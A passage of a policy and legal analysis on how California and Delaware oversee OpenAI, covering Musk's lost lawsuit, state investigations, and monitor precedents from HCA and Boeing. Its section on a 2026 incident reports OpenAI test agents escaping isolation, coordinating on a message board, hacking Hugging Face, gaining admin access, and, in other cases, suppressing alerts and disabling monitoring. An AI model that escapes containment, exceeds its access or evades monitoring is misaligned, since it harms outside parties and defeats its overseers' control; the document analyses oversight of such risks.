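Elon Musk had much less time, and he lost because of it. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they "stole a charity". He also sued Microsoft for allegedly helping them. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to order more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and reverse the restructuring.

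After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took about 90 minutes on May 18, 2026, to find that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explained that he had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury thought he had known about the conduct as early as 2021. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims.

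The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company OpenAI set up in 2019, but the jury did not have to decide whether they were right. The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not making Musk's claims and have longer to bring their own. An investment analyst quoted in the article thought the verdict had mostly removed the question of whether OpenAI broke its mission, and for Musk it may have.

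Both attorneys general had limited their involvement in Musk's lawsuit. Musk had named Bonta as a party, but Bonta asked to be dismissed in early 2025, citing the constitutional rule that generally protects states from suits in federal court (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). Jennings told the court in a brief that she was reviewing the restructuring herself (Law360, *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*, 2025).

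Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is not clear whether he has. By July 2026 his company xAI had an appeal against OpenAI there in a separate trade-secrets case, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). If Musk appeals and wins, the likely result is another trial rather than a ruling that OpenAI must restore its old structure.

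Musk's case leaves a small opening for private enforcement. He says he gave money for a particular charitable purpose, and his suit got as far as a trial. The judge had indicated earlier, as Obsolete reported, that she could block the restructuring if he had the right to sue. Few people are in that position. Someone who uses ChatGPT or worries about what OpenAI is building has no contract with the company and no donation on which to base a claim. They could ask Bonta for permission to sue on the state's behalf, as Musk did, but Bonta can refuse. And under the Supervision Act, no court can change or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case.

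## The Hugging Face attack of 2026 and the two states' response

Nine months after Bonta and Jennings let the recapitalization go ahead, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of AI agents during a test, and the agents attacked Hugging Face. Both attorneys general later subpoenaed OpenAI, and Bonta sued it. The attack was the first serious test of whether the conditions kept the two states informed.

### The attack and OpenAI's review

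An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, running code on its servers, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

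OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for about two months. The dates below come from the coalition's account, which draws on OpenAI's reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents began exchanging messages on an improvised message board | A team at OpenAI noticed in May but did not see why it mattered |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that it need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
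| July 4 to 7 | Agents crashed an internal server; OpenAI patched it and resumed testing | OpenAI staff |
| Mid-July | Agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend | Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, though not who was responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI could not have warned anyone during the attack because it did not realize what had happened until after Hugging Face's disclosure. The automated monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. But the company could have reported the events of June 27 and July 4 to the attorneys general. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

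OpenAI investigated the attack under the oversight of the Safety and Security Committee. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, published a short independent investigation. The committee was the obvious body to oversee the review, but it may have been judging its own work, since it is responsible for safety practices during model development. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. If it had, the committee's members were reviewing their own failure to act; otherwise, the PBC had gone two months without telling the committee about those signs.

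The committee had intervened in releases before. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit on May 12, the day the agents started using their message board. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee can slow a release, although it leaves open what would happen if managers resisted. The committee's power over releases didn't help here because the attack came from a test, and nobody was asking to release anything.

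Less reassuringly, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". The coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the PBC. An engineer worried about the agents in May would therefore have had no obvious person to tell at the Foundation, apart from a few part-time directors.

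### Other states acted first

Many states were already investigating OpenAI over its chatbots. In June, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed documents on subjects such as advertising, health data and the treatment of minors, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). That investigation concerned how OpenAI treated its users, but the victim of the Hugging Face attack was another company, and the models involved were still being tested.

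By August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, a coalition led by Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, had written to Sam Altman. Stan (2026) counted 15 states in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, while Forkast named 16. The coalition told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls, and warned Altman that a court could impose sanctions if the company did not. It also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until the company could do so "in a controlled and responsible way", according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026).

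The letter could not require OpenAI to stop testing. The demand to preserve records had more force, because a judge can punish a company that destroys evidence while expecting a lawsuit. It was also urgent, because OpenAI had already wiped the agents' message board once, as a side effect of rebuilding the system the agents had crashed.

California and Delaware were not among the states that Forkast named. Bonta and Jennings may have thought they didn't need to join, since OpenAI had already promised them regular meetings.

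On August 24 Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced an investigation into whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer protection laws. He also subpoenaed the company, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the relevant authorities. Marshall had no agreement with OpenAI and no special responsibility for its nonprofit, yet he demanded evidence about five weeks before Bonta did.

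### California's investigation

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He told a conference that month that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, and called the matter "a top priority", according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. He also joined attorneys general from both parties in urging Congress to regulate the developers of large AI models.

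California Attorney General Bonta served his subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he said his office was asking "additional questions" about cybersecurity incidents and risks, which suggests it had already asked the company some. He also invited anyone with information about such incidents to contact the state, so he evidently wanted sources other than OpenAI.

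Bonta did not mention the memorandum in this announcement. He presented himself as the state's "top law enforcement official", with a duty to find out whether AI developers were obeying California law. He could also have investigated as the supervisor of OpenAI's charity, but he did not present himself in that role.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company looked forward to continuing to work with Bonta's office and would provide information about the incident. Less than seven weeks later, Bonta accused the company of stonewalling. That is a short time for a large company to search its records, and lawyers often spend weeks negotiating what a subpoena covers. But Bonta refers to "subpoenas" in the complaint, so his office had made more than one formal demand.

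### Delaware's subpoena

The Delaware Department of Justice has also served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, Baker reported on November 2, more than three months after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack.

Baker pointed out that the subpoena came a year after the restructuring. The timing alone does not show that Jennings was enforcing the conditions, because she could have issued the subpoena without them. Delaware law lets the attorney general subpoena witnesses and evidence in matters of public peace, safety and justice. She could also investigate OpenAI for deceiving consumers, or investigate the Foundation on behalf of its beneficiaries.

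If Jennings is concerned about deception, she needs to know what OpenAI told its customers about its testing. If she is concerned about the charity, she needs to know when Kolter learned of the June 27 decision to let the test continue, whether the Foundation's directors asked about it, and who decided to resume testing on July 7. Delaware is better placed to pursue the questions about the charity, because its law governs the directors' duties and California's lawsuit is mainly about how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public.

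### What California alleges

Bonta filed his suit on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court, which would also hear a dispute over the memorandum. He named the Foundation and the PBC as defendants, along with up to 100 people or companies he may identify later.

Bonta cites two laws in the caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*: the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's claim-by-claim account, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, describes only those two. Bonta summarizes his case in the complaint's first eight paragraphs without mentioning the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee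 or OpenAI's charitable mission.

He mainly alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from. He says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were already misusing other organizations' systems, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests. He also alleges that agents got into software databases and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. According to IBTimes UK, one of the incidents he cites involved non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

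Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". In October 2025 the California Department of Justice announced that the concessions he secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized", which they did not do if his complaint is right.

This comes very close to accusing OpenAI of breaking the mission-only rule, because directors who allowed dangerous tests for the sake of growth would probably have broken it. Not For Private Gain had already rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, partly because of the attack. But the rule applies to directors, and the publicly known decisions, such as letting the test continue on June 27, look like staff decisions. To prove a breach, Bonta would have to show what the directors knew and why they acted as they did.

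### Why Bonta did not sue on the memorandum

Bonta had good reasons to prefer the two laws he chose. He can sue the PBC directly under both, whereas only the Foundation is a party to the memorandum. He can ask for civil penalties, which the memorandum does not provide. He can also rely on what OpenAI did and what it told the public, without having to prove what the board discussed. OpenAI never promised in the memorandum to keep its test environments secure or to report agents that escaped from them.

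SB 53, California's law on advanced AI developers, would have been a more obvious choice for an AI accident. OpenAI can face penalties under it for failing to follow its own *Frontier Governance Framework*. But Not For Private Gain noted that this framework largely covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. OpenAI could have argued that the framework did not apply to those agents.

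But this choice makes it easier for OpenAI to complain, as Pusateri did, that the state is singling out one company for a problem all the big AI labs have found. Bonta could bring the same two claims against any AI company whose agents escaped during a test, including companies that have promised California nothing. NPR noted that Anthropic and Meta have both found that their own systems broke into places they shouldn't have. Pusateri could not have made that complaint about a claim under the memorandum, since only OpenAI signed it.

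Bonta left the memorandum out of his two claims, but he could still use it as evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to do, or ask the court for permission to add a claim later. The claims do not cover the concerns about charitable assets and conflicts of interest that led EyesOnOpenAI to ask him in May to reopen the deal, according to the Economic Security Project.

### "Over 80 times"

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta and his office have since described these cases less carefully. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office called it one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA. IBTimes UK correctly noted that these were cases reported by OpenAI, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control might mean that an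 agent visited a forbidden website or that it broke into another company.

Bonta also does not date the 80 incidents in the passage where he gives the figure. If most of them happened before July, OpenAI had ample warning and much to report to the two states at their regular meetings. If it discovered most of them while reviewing its records afterward, it failed to notice them at the time, which is also alarming.

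The second main dispute is over what OpenAI has told investigators. Bonta alleges the company refused to give his office details of the full range of incidents. He says it answered his subpoenas with published information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) says Bonta is accusing OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations. According to NPR, he also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

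OpenAI disputes this account. Pusateri told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done. He cited the technical report, the independent report, the safeguards OpenAI had strengthened and the organizations it had notified. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and quicker intervention when agents misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

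OpenAI's answer is only partly convincing. Most of the openness it describes concerns the attack on Hugging Face, which had already become public, while Bonta is asking about the other incidents. But "stonewalling" is too strong if it means that OpenAI told him nothing new, because the company gave his office the figure of more than 80, which NPR reported was higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

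No court has ruled on any of this. Bonta was still promoting the suit in his newsletter on November 22, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after being served to respond in court, so OpenAI's response was not due before mid-December.

### Did the conditions give either state a warning?

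There is no public evidence that either attorney general knew about the escaping agents before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The meetings are private, so it's possible that someone mentioned the message board at one of them. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI's own staff did not understand at first what they had found, and neither Bonta nor Jennings has claimed advance notice.

OpenAI could also have kept every promise about meetings without telling the attorneys general about the agents in time. The period from May 12 to July 16 was 65 days, less than a quarter, so it may not have included a regular meeting. The memorandum's express terms, including the 21-day notice, did not require OpenAI to report the agents between meetings.

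Jennings told Delaware Public Media that she was also counting on the committee's safety expert to report problems immediately, but that expert, Paul Christiano, did not join until September 9, 2026. During the summer, only Kolter could have alerted her, and only if somebody had told him.

The meetings should have been more useful after the attack. If OpenAI held them about three months apart, at least one fell between its disclosure on July 21 and California's lawsuit on November 16. Bonta's staff could have put the attack on the agenda and asked for an extra meeting. They had evidently been in contact with OpenAI before the subpoena, because by then they were asking "additional" questions. Yet Bonta told the court in November that he still did not know the full extent of the problem.

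Investigators have reasons to use subpoenas even when meetings have worked, so the subpoenas are not proof that the meetings had failed. A lawyer preparing a case needs documents that a court will accept, and an answer given at a meeting is easy to dispute later. Bonta might well have served a subpoena even if the company had told him everything, and so might Jennings, especially once she knew that California might sue.

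Bonta's complaint about the answers is stronger evidence. If OpenAI had spoken freely at the meetings, he would have had much less reason to object that its written response contained too little. He has an interest in making the company look secretive, and no judge has examined what it handed over. But even if OpenAI's conduct is read as generously as possible, a year of regular contact did not give him an account of the incidents that he could rely on.

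The lawsuit may get Bonta more information. Each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Because the Foundation is a defendant, Bonta can ask for the minutes of the Safety and Security Committee, which the memorandum gives him no clear right to see. He could also question Kolter about when OpenAI first told the committee about the agents. OpenAI would probably object to some of these requests, but a judge would rule on the objections, and OpenAI could not put off answering until the next quarterly meeting.

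### Penalties, court orders and outside oversight

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, hand back money it gained through unfair competition, give up profits and pay civil penalties. Neither IBTimes UK nor the Associated Press lists an outside monitor among these requests.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how a judge counts violations. If the judge treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If the judge instead counted a violation for every Californian customer who had been misled about safety, the total could reach billions of dollars.

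The Foundation would have to pay its own share, which is awkward because it is a charity and Bonta's job includes protecting its assets. There is a fair argument for making it pay, since the Foundation controls the PBC and was supposed to supervise it. But a large penalty would take money from the charity's beneficiaries because its directors, most of whom also sit on the PBC's board, had failed to do their job. Collecting the money from the PBC would be better, although the Foundation would still lose a little as a shareholder.

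An order to change OpenAI's practices would matter more. A judge could require secure test environments and working monitors, but would then need a way to check whether OpenAI had complied. According to the Associated Press, Bonta notes in the complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI could therefore sincerely report that it was complying and be wrong.

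An outside monitor would be a sensible response, and Bonta could seek one even if he didn't ask for it at the start. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a judge issue any order necessary to prevent an unfair practice, including one appointing a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of property for the court. OpenAI could also accept a monitor in a settlement. In either case, the monitor's authority would come from the court's order, so Bonta wouldn't have to rely on a strained reading of the memorandum.

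A lawsuit by Florida could also lead to outside oversight of OpenAI. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue the company, over harm that it says ChatGPT has caused to users, including minors. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs asked the court to stop practices that it considers deceptive and unfair, and to abate what it calls a dangerous public nuisance. It also wants to hold Altman personally liable. If Florida wins, the judge could appoint a third party to check that OpenAI obeys the court's order, without involving Bonta or Jennings.

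That oversight would probably be narrower than California needs. Florida's case is about a product already in use, so an outsider appointed to enforce an order there might examine how ChatGPT responds to teenagers but never see a test of an unreleased model. By the time Bonta sued, at least eight states had brought cases about harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press. Such cases could leave OpenAI with several overseers for its chatbot but none for the kind of testing that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

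## A monitored conversion: HCA's purchase of Mission Hospital

Josh Stein, then North Carolina's attorney general, insisted on an outside monitor when HCA Healthcare bought Mission Health in 2019. HCA is the largest for-profit hospital chain in the world, and Mission Health was a nonprofit system of six hospitals. Its flagship, Mission Hospital in Asheville, provides the most specialized care in the western part of the state. Stein negotiated conditions and agreed not to object to the sale, much as Bonta and Jennings later did with OpenAI's restructuring. Two firms, one after the other, have monitored HCA since late 2019, and the state has been suing it since December 2023, so there is a fairly long record of what a monitor adds.

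### The sale and its conditions

Mission Health signed its first agreement with HCA on August 30, 2018, and notified Stein two days later. State law requires a charity to give this notice before selling most of its property. The statute gives the attorney general 30 days to respond, with the option of 30 more, according to the North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026). Stein did not answer until January 16, 2019.

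The law let Attorney General Stein check only whether the price was fair and whether the money would stay in charitable use, as he later explained in North Carolina's *Complaint* (2023) against HCA. The deal passed both tests. An expert hired by his office and another hired by Mission Health found the price fair, and the proceeds of the $1.5 billion sale went to a new charity, Dogwood Health Trust. But Stein feared that HCA would cut medical services to raise its profits, so he asked for more than the statute entitled him to.

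The attorney general's letter of non-objection, *Proposed asset transfer by Mission Health System, Inc* (North Carolina Department of Justice, 2019), lists the concessions his office obtained. HCA promised to keep certain services at five smaller local hospitals for ten years instead of five. It also accepted a monitor, agreed that the attorney general could enforce its main promises, and agreed to use the state's Business Court instead of private arbitration. HCA signed the amended purchase agreement on January 31, 2019.

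Stein has a better defendant than Bonta does. An HCA subsidiary signed the purchase agreement, so the state can sue the business that runs the hospital, whereas Bonta's memorandum binds only OpenAI's Foundation. But Stein must first notify Dogwood that it has failed to enforce a promise, under section 13.13(b), quoted in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Key terms before and after Attorney General’s Office negotiations*. If Dogwood takes no appropriate action within 40 days, he can sue in its name.

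Dogwood neither owns the hospitals nor appoints their directors, so it has no power over them comparable to the Foundation's power over the PBC. But it is much more independent of HCA than the Foundation is of the PBC. Stein obtained a commitment that nobody employed by HCA, or with a material business relationship with it, would sit on Dogwood's board. Most of the Foundation's directors don't have that kind of independence from the PBC.

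### Who the monitor is and what it can see

Dogwood hires the monitor and presumably pays it. The first monitor was Gibbins Advisors, a healthcare consulting firm that Stein approved in October 2019. Affiliated Monitors, a Boston firm, took over on April 1, 2024. HCA and Stein both approved the change, according to *New monitor to oversee HCA's Mission Health purchase* in Becker's Hospital Review. HCA therefore had a say in who would monitor it, as companies do in federal monitorships.

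The monitor reviews 15 commitments, including promises to keep hospitals open, continue listed services, stay in Medicare, and treat poorer patients free or at a discount. HCA must give the monitor the information it needs to review the main commitments. Gibbins's job also included reading financial reports and inspecting the hospitals, as Becker's Hospital Review reported when the firm was chosen. Bonta obtained neither of these rights over OpenAI.

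At the five local hospitals, HCA may not stop a listed service before 2029 without written consent from both the monitor and a local advisory board, unless events beyond HCA's control intervene. Certain changes to the charity-care policy also need the monitor's consent. But the monitor has no veto over service cuts at Mission Hospital itself, the region's most important hospital. HCA can drop a listed service there, including emergency or cancer care, if an eight-member Advisory Board agrees, and HCA appoints half of that board.

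Stein's letter sets no end date for the monitor's work. HCA's main promises last ten years, to January 2029, and some continue after that in a weaker form. For example, HCA must still keep up Mission Hospital's services unless it can show a shortage of doctors, a large fall in patient numbers or a similar change.

### Emergency and cancer care in the 2023 review

Each annual review begins with HCA's report on the previous calendar year, due at the end of April. HCA sends the report to the attorney general, the Advisory Board, Dogwood and the monitor, which examines it between May and July, according to The Urban News' *HCA Healthcare Notified of Potential Noncompliance*.

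In 2023 Mission Hospital lost most of its cancer doctors. An outside oncology group ended its contract, and the hospital's last employed medical oncologist left. Oncologists employed by Mission saw 128 new patients in December 2022 and 10 in December 2023. Federal inspectors also found the emergency department so short of nurses that patients were in "immediate jeopardy", the most serious finding a hospital can receive.

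HCA nonetheless reported in spring 2024 that it had kept all its commitments. It wrote that it "did not discontinue the provision of the services" on the list, using nearly the same language as in earlier years, according to Mountain Xpress' *HCA hands itself a clean bill of health for Mission sale agreement*.

Affiliated Monitors was less satisfied. In its *Independent Monitors Report for the Fifth Annual Compliance Review Cycle* (2024), dated July 12, it found potential noncompliance in three areas. Dogwood put them to HCA in a letter on July 29, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Monitor finds noncompliance issues at HCA Mission Hospital* reported:

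- HCA had reduced staff in cancer care and in emergency and trauma care.
- The hospital had been in immediate jeopardy from December 19, 2023, to June 11, 2024, although HCA had promised to stay in good standing with Medicare and Medicaid.
- HCA had changed its charity-care policy, particularly on liens against patients, without getting approval.

These were the first adverse findings since the sale, according to WUNC's *New independent monitor finds HCA in potential noncompliance at Mission* (2024). Dogwood could now negotiate with HCA and, if that failed, go to court. But Dogwood's lawyer, Rachel Ryan, told Mountain Xpress that the only remedy under the agreement is specific performance, meaning that HCA would have to do what it promised but would not be fined.

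WUNC's *Latest HCA oversight report highlights outstanding Mission ER, oncology care issues* (2025) reported that by July 2025 the Medicare and charity-care issues had been resolved and only emergency and cancer care remained. The independent monitor (IM) had declined to decide that matter, writing that the Superior Court, "and not the IM", was the best place to settle it, according to Our Local Community Online's *Dogwood Health*. That was reasonable, because Stein had already sued over the same services.

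The process is slow. If the hospital was short of nurses in January 2023, the monitor's findings about it would not appear until July 2024. Ryan acknowledged that residents want to report what is happening to them now, while the agreement requires Dogwood to review the previous year. OpenAI's quarterly meetings should reveal problems sooner, provided that OpenAI's people speak freely at them.

### Stein sues before the monitor objects

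Stein sent Dogwood his formal notice on October 31, 2023, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Stein’s Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023). He sued for breach of the purchase agreement on December 14. The monitor had made no adverse findings by then, and HCA defended itself by telling the press that the monitor had confirmed its compliance, as Healthcare Dive reported.

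Either conditions were acceptable until 2023 or Gibbins missed a problem that residents could see. Stein's complaint cites newspaper reports of nurses and patients complaining about staff shortages as early as February 2020. Gibbins may have read the agreement as HCA did, counting a service as provided even if it was badly staffed. In any case, its clean reports made the attorney general's job harder.

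He had to find his evidence elsewhere. He asked HCA for documents, and its lawyer called the request "a bald attempt to obtain prelitigation discovery", according to WHQR (2023). Stein built the complaint on affidavits from doctors, nurses, paramedics and patients, along with local journalism and federal data. He alleged that:

- patients spent an average of 236 minutes in Mission's emergency department, against 175 across North Carolina and 161 nationally
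- one nurse sometimes had to look after as many as 28 patients in a processing area set up in the waiting room
- the number of fully staffed cancer beds had fallen from 44 to 24 since the sale
- patients with leukemia or lymphoma had to travel to Charlotte or the Raleigh area for chemotherapy they could once have had in Asheville

Stein asked the court to declare HCA in breach and order it to restore the services. He did not ask for penalties, which the agreement does not provide for.

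### Four phrases in dispute

HCA mainly argued that it had promised much less than Stein thought. Jeff Jackson took over the case when Stein became governor. On July 27, 2026, Judge Julianna Theall Earp ruled on the competing interpretations of what HCA had promised.

| Wording of the agreement | The state's reading | HCA's reading | Judge Earp's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCA "shall not discontinue" listed services | Keep them at least at the level before the sale | Do not eliminate any of them completely | Ambiguous; left for trial |
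| The "provision" of those services | Do whatever is necessary to treat patients | Supply space, staff and equipment for doctors who choose to come | The state is right |
| "Oncology Services" | Includes complex blood cancers | Excludes them | Ambiguous; left for trial |
| Emergency care "generally consistent with the current Level II Trauma Program" | Dangerous understaffing breaks the promise | Occasional lapses are allowed, and the hospital kept its Level II rating | Unclear; left for trial |

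Earp rejected HCA's reading of "provision," saying, "If HCA wanted a different result, it should have said so." Under that reading, a hospital with empty operating rooms and no surgeons would have complied, so the promise would have been almost worthless.

The other disputes are closer. On blood cancers, HCA could point to a July 2018 draft that listed "hematology/oncology"; the parties later dropped "hematology". HCA also said it had treated at least four such patients since 2023. Jackson's lawyers replied that these were desperate cases and that the hospital otherwise no longer offered the service. On emergency care, the trauma standards limit an intensive-care nurse to two patients. Two employees testified that nurses commonly had three, while the hospital's former chief nurse said there were fewer than four breaches a month. Earp thought a factfinder could decide that even 48 breaches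 a year were too many to be "generally consistent".

Jackson's office announced in *AG Jackson Wins Key Arguments as HCA/Mission Hospital Case Proceeds to Trial* (North Carolina Department of Justice, 2026) that "all claims" would go to trial, which slightly overstates the ruling. Both breach claims survived, but Earp threw out the allegation that the hospital had lacked ear, nose and throat surgeons, because the state had identified no evidence for it.

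Earp retired on August 1, and the case passed to Judge Mark Davis, according to WHQR's *Judge allows NC attorney general's lawsuit against HCA over Mission Hospital* (2026). *Hospital Operator Challenges NC AG's Power Over Merger* (Fowler, 2026) reports that HCA tried again to end the case in October, arguing that the attorney general has no power to enforce an agreement between two private parties. HCA appears to have accepted that power in section 13.13(b), although the two sides also dispute whether Stein gave Dogwood proper notice before using it. Jackson's office was still defending its right to sue on November 23, according to *NC AG Defends Suit Over Alleged Hospital Quality Shortfalls* (Price, 2026). Nearly three years after Stein sued, no court has decided whether HCA broke its promise.

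### Promises a monitor can check

The monitor did best where HCA's promise was specific. HCA needed approval for certain changes to its charity-care policy, and an outsider with access to the records could tell whether it had that approval. The monitor raised this issue, which Stein had not sued over, and it was settled within a year without a judge. The monitor had no such test for the promise not to "discontinue" a service, because nobody had agreed how far a service could decline before it counted as discontinued.

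The vagueness was deliberate. Emails in the court record show that Ronald Paulus, Mission Health's chief executive, wanted the agreement to protect the hospital's services roughly as they were in 2018, but HCA would accept only a fixed list. Paulus agreed, calling the concession "incredibly painful", and wrote that he trusted HCA to continue the obvious things that weren't on the list.

Stein's office had a chance to fix this. During the review, its lawyer Jennifer Harrod told colleagues that Mission's board believed HCA had agreed to keep current services at current levels. "That's not what the APA says", she wrote, referring to the purchase agreement. Jackson's lawyers now argue that she meant all of the hospital's services, not just the listed ones. Even so, the office could have asked HCA to spell out what it owed.

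It did so for the local hospitals, where the amended agreement defines emergency care by state regulations or a list of required capabilities, and requires surgery to be at least as safe and good as at the median comparable HCA hospital. A monitor could check those terms against records. Stein's office left the wording for Mission Hospital unchanged, and the parties are disputing it, so Earp's criticism of HCA for not saying what it meant applies to the state too.

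A monitor at OpenAI would face the same difficulty with the Safety and Security Committee's loosely defined approval right. The monitor could find out whether the committee had voted on a model, but might well leave it to a court to decide whether a vote was required, as Affiliated Monitors did with HCA's services.

Better access would not have solved everything either. HCA had agreed to give the monitor information, yet Carolina Public Press reported that in the second year of adverse findings, the monitor complained of delays and secrecy that seriously undermined accountability. Bonta made a similar complaint about OpenAI, but the monitor could publish its complaint in an annual report without filing a lawsuit. Residents of western North Carolina therefore know more about how HCA treats its overseer than Californians know about OpenAI's quarterly meetings.

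Publicity has not made HCA comply, though. In July 2026 the monitor again reported potential noncompliance, this time for 2025. HCA had ended an industrial rehabilitation service and continued to reduce access to others, and federal inspectors had again found immediate jeopardy at Mission Hospital. Dogwood wrote to the attorney general about the findings, according to Clifford (2026). Under the agreement, a court could at most order HCA to keep the promises it made in 2019.

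## Oversight of Boeing with and without a monitor

Between 2021 and 2025 federal prosecutors negotiated three agreements with Boeing over the 737 MAX, after two crashes of the airliner killed 346 people. In 2021 they let the company report on itself. In 2024 they proposed an independent monitor, but a judge rejected the agreement and the monitor never started work. In 2025 they accepted a consultant instead. Boeing is a useful comparison for OpenAI because prosecutors relied for three years on regular meetings with the company, much as Bonta and Jennings do now.

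The terms in the table come mainly from the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) and *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea agreement (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the overseer? | There was none; Boeing reported on itself | Prosecutors, from six candidates, after Boeing struck one | Boeing proposes a consultant and prosecutors approve |
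| What access did the overseer have? | Prosecutors could ask for documents and interviews | All documents, sites and staff relevant to the monitor's task | The consultant helps with Boeing's own reviews and watches its tests |
| Who read the reports? | Prosecutors | Prosecutors and Boeing's board, with a public summary | Prosecutors |
| How long did it last? | Three years | Three years | Two years |
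| What could a breach cost? | A trial on the charge already filed, and possibly others | Further charges on top of a conviction | Prosecution for the original fraud, on a new charge |

Prosecutors could extend any of the three by up to a year if Boeing broke its terms.

### A charge on hold

The 737 MAX had software that could automatically push the plane's nose down. Boeing first designed it to act only in an extreme high-speed turn, then extended it to almost the plane's whole speed range. Two of Boeing's technical pilots hid the change from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who decide how much training pilots need. Those officials approved a short computer course instead of flight simulator sessions, which saved Boeing $243.6 million.

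On January 7, 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a deferred prosecution agreement that put the charge on hold for three years. If Boeing kept its promises, prosecutors would ask the court to dismiss the charge six months after that period ended. If they decided it had not, they could prosecute. Boeing also admitted the facts and agreed not to dispute them at a trial, so most of the case against it was already proved. It agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families.

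Prosecutors gave several reasons for not requiring a monitor. Few employees had taken part in the fraud, senior managers had not helped them, and other Boeing staff had told a different part of the FAA about the software's wider use. Boeing had also improved its compliance program and agreed to meet with prosecutors and report to them, so the meetings partly substituted for a monitor.

The same agreement contains reasons to trust Boeing less. Boeing's conduct had "frustrated" the first six months of the investigation, and the company had a 1989 criminal conviction and a 2006 settlement over an employee's procurement fraud.

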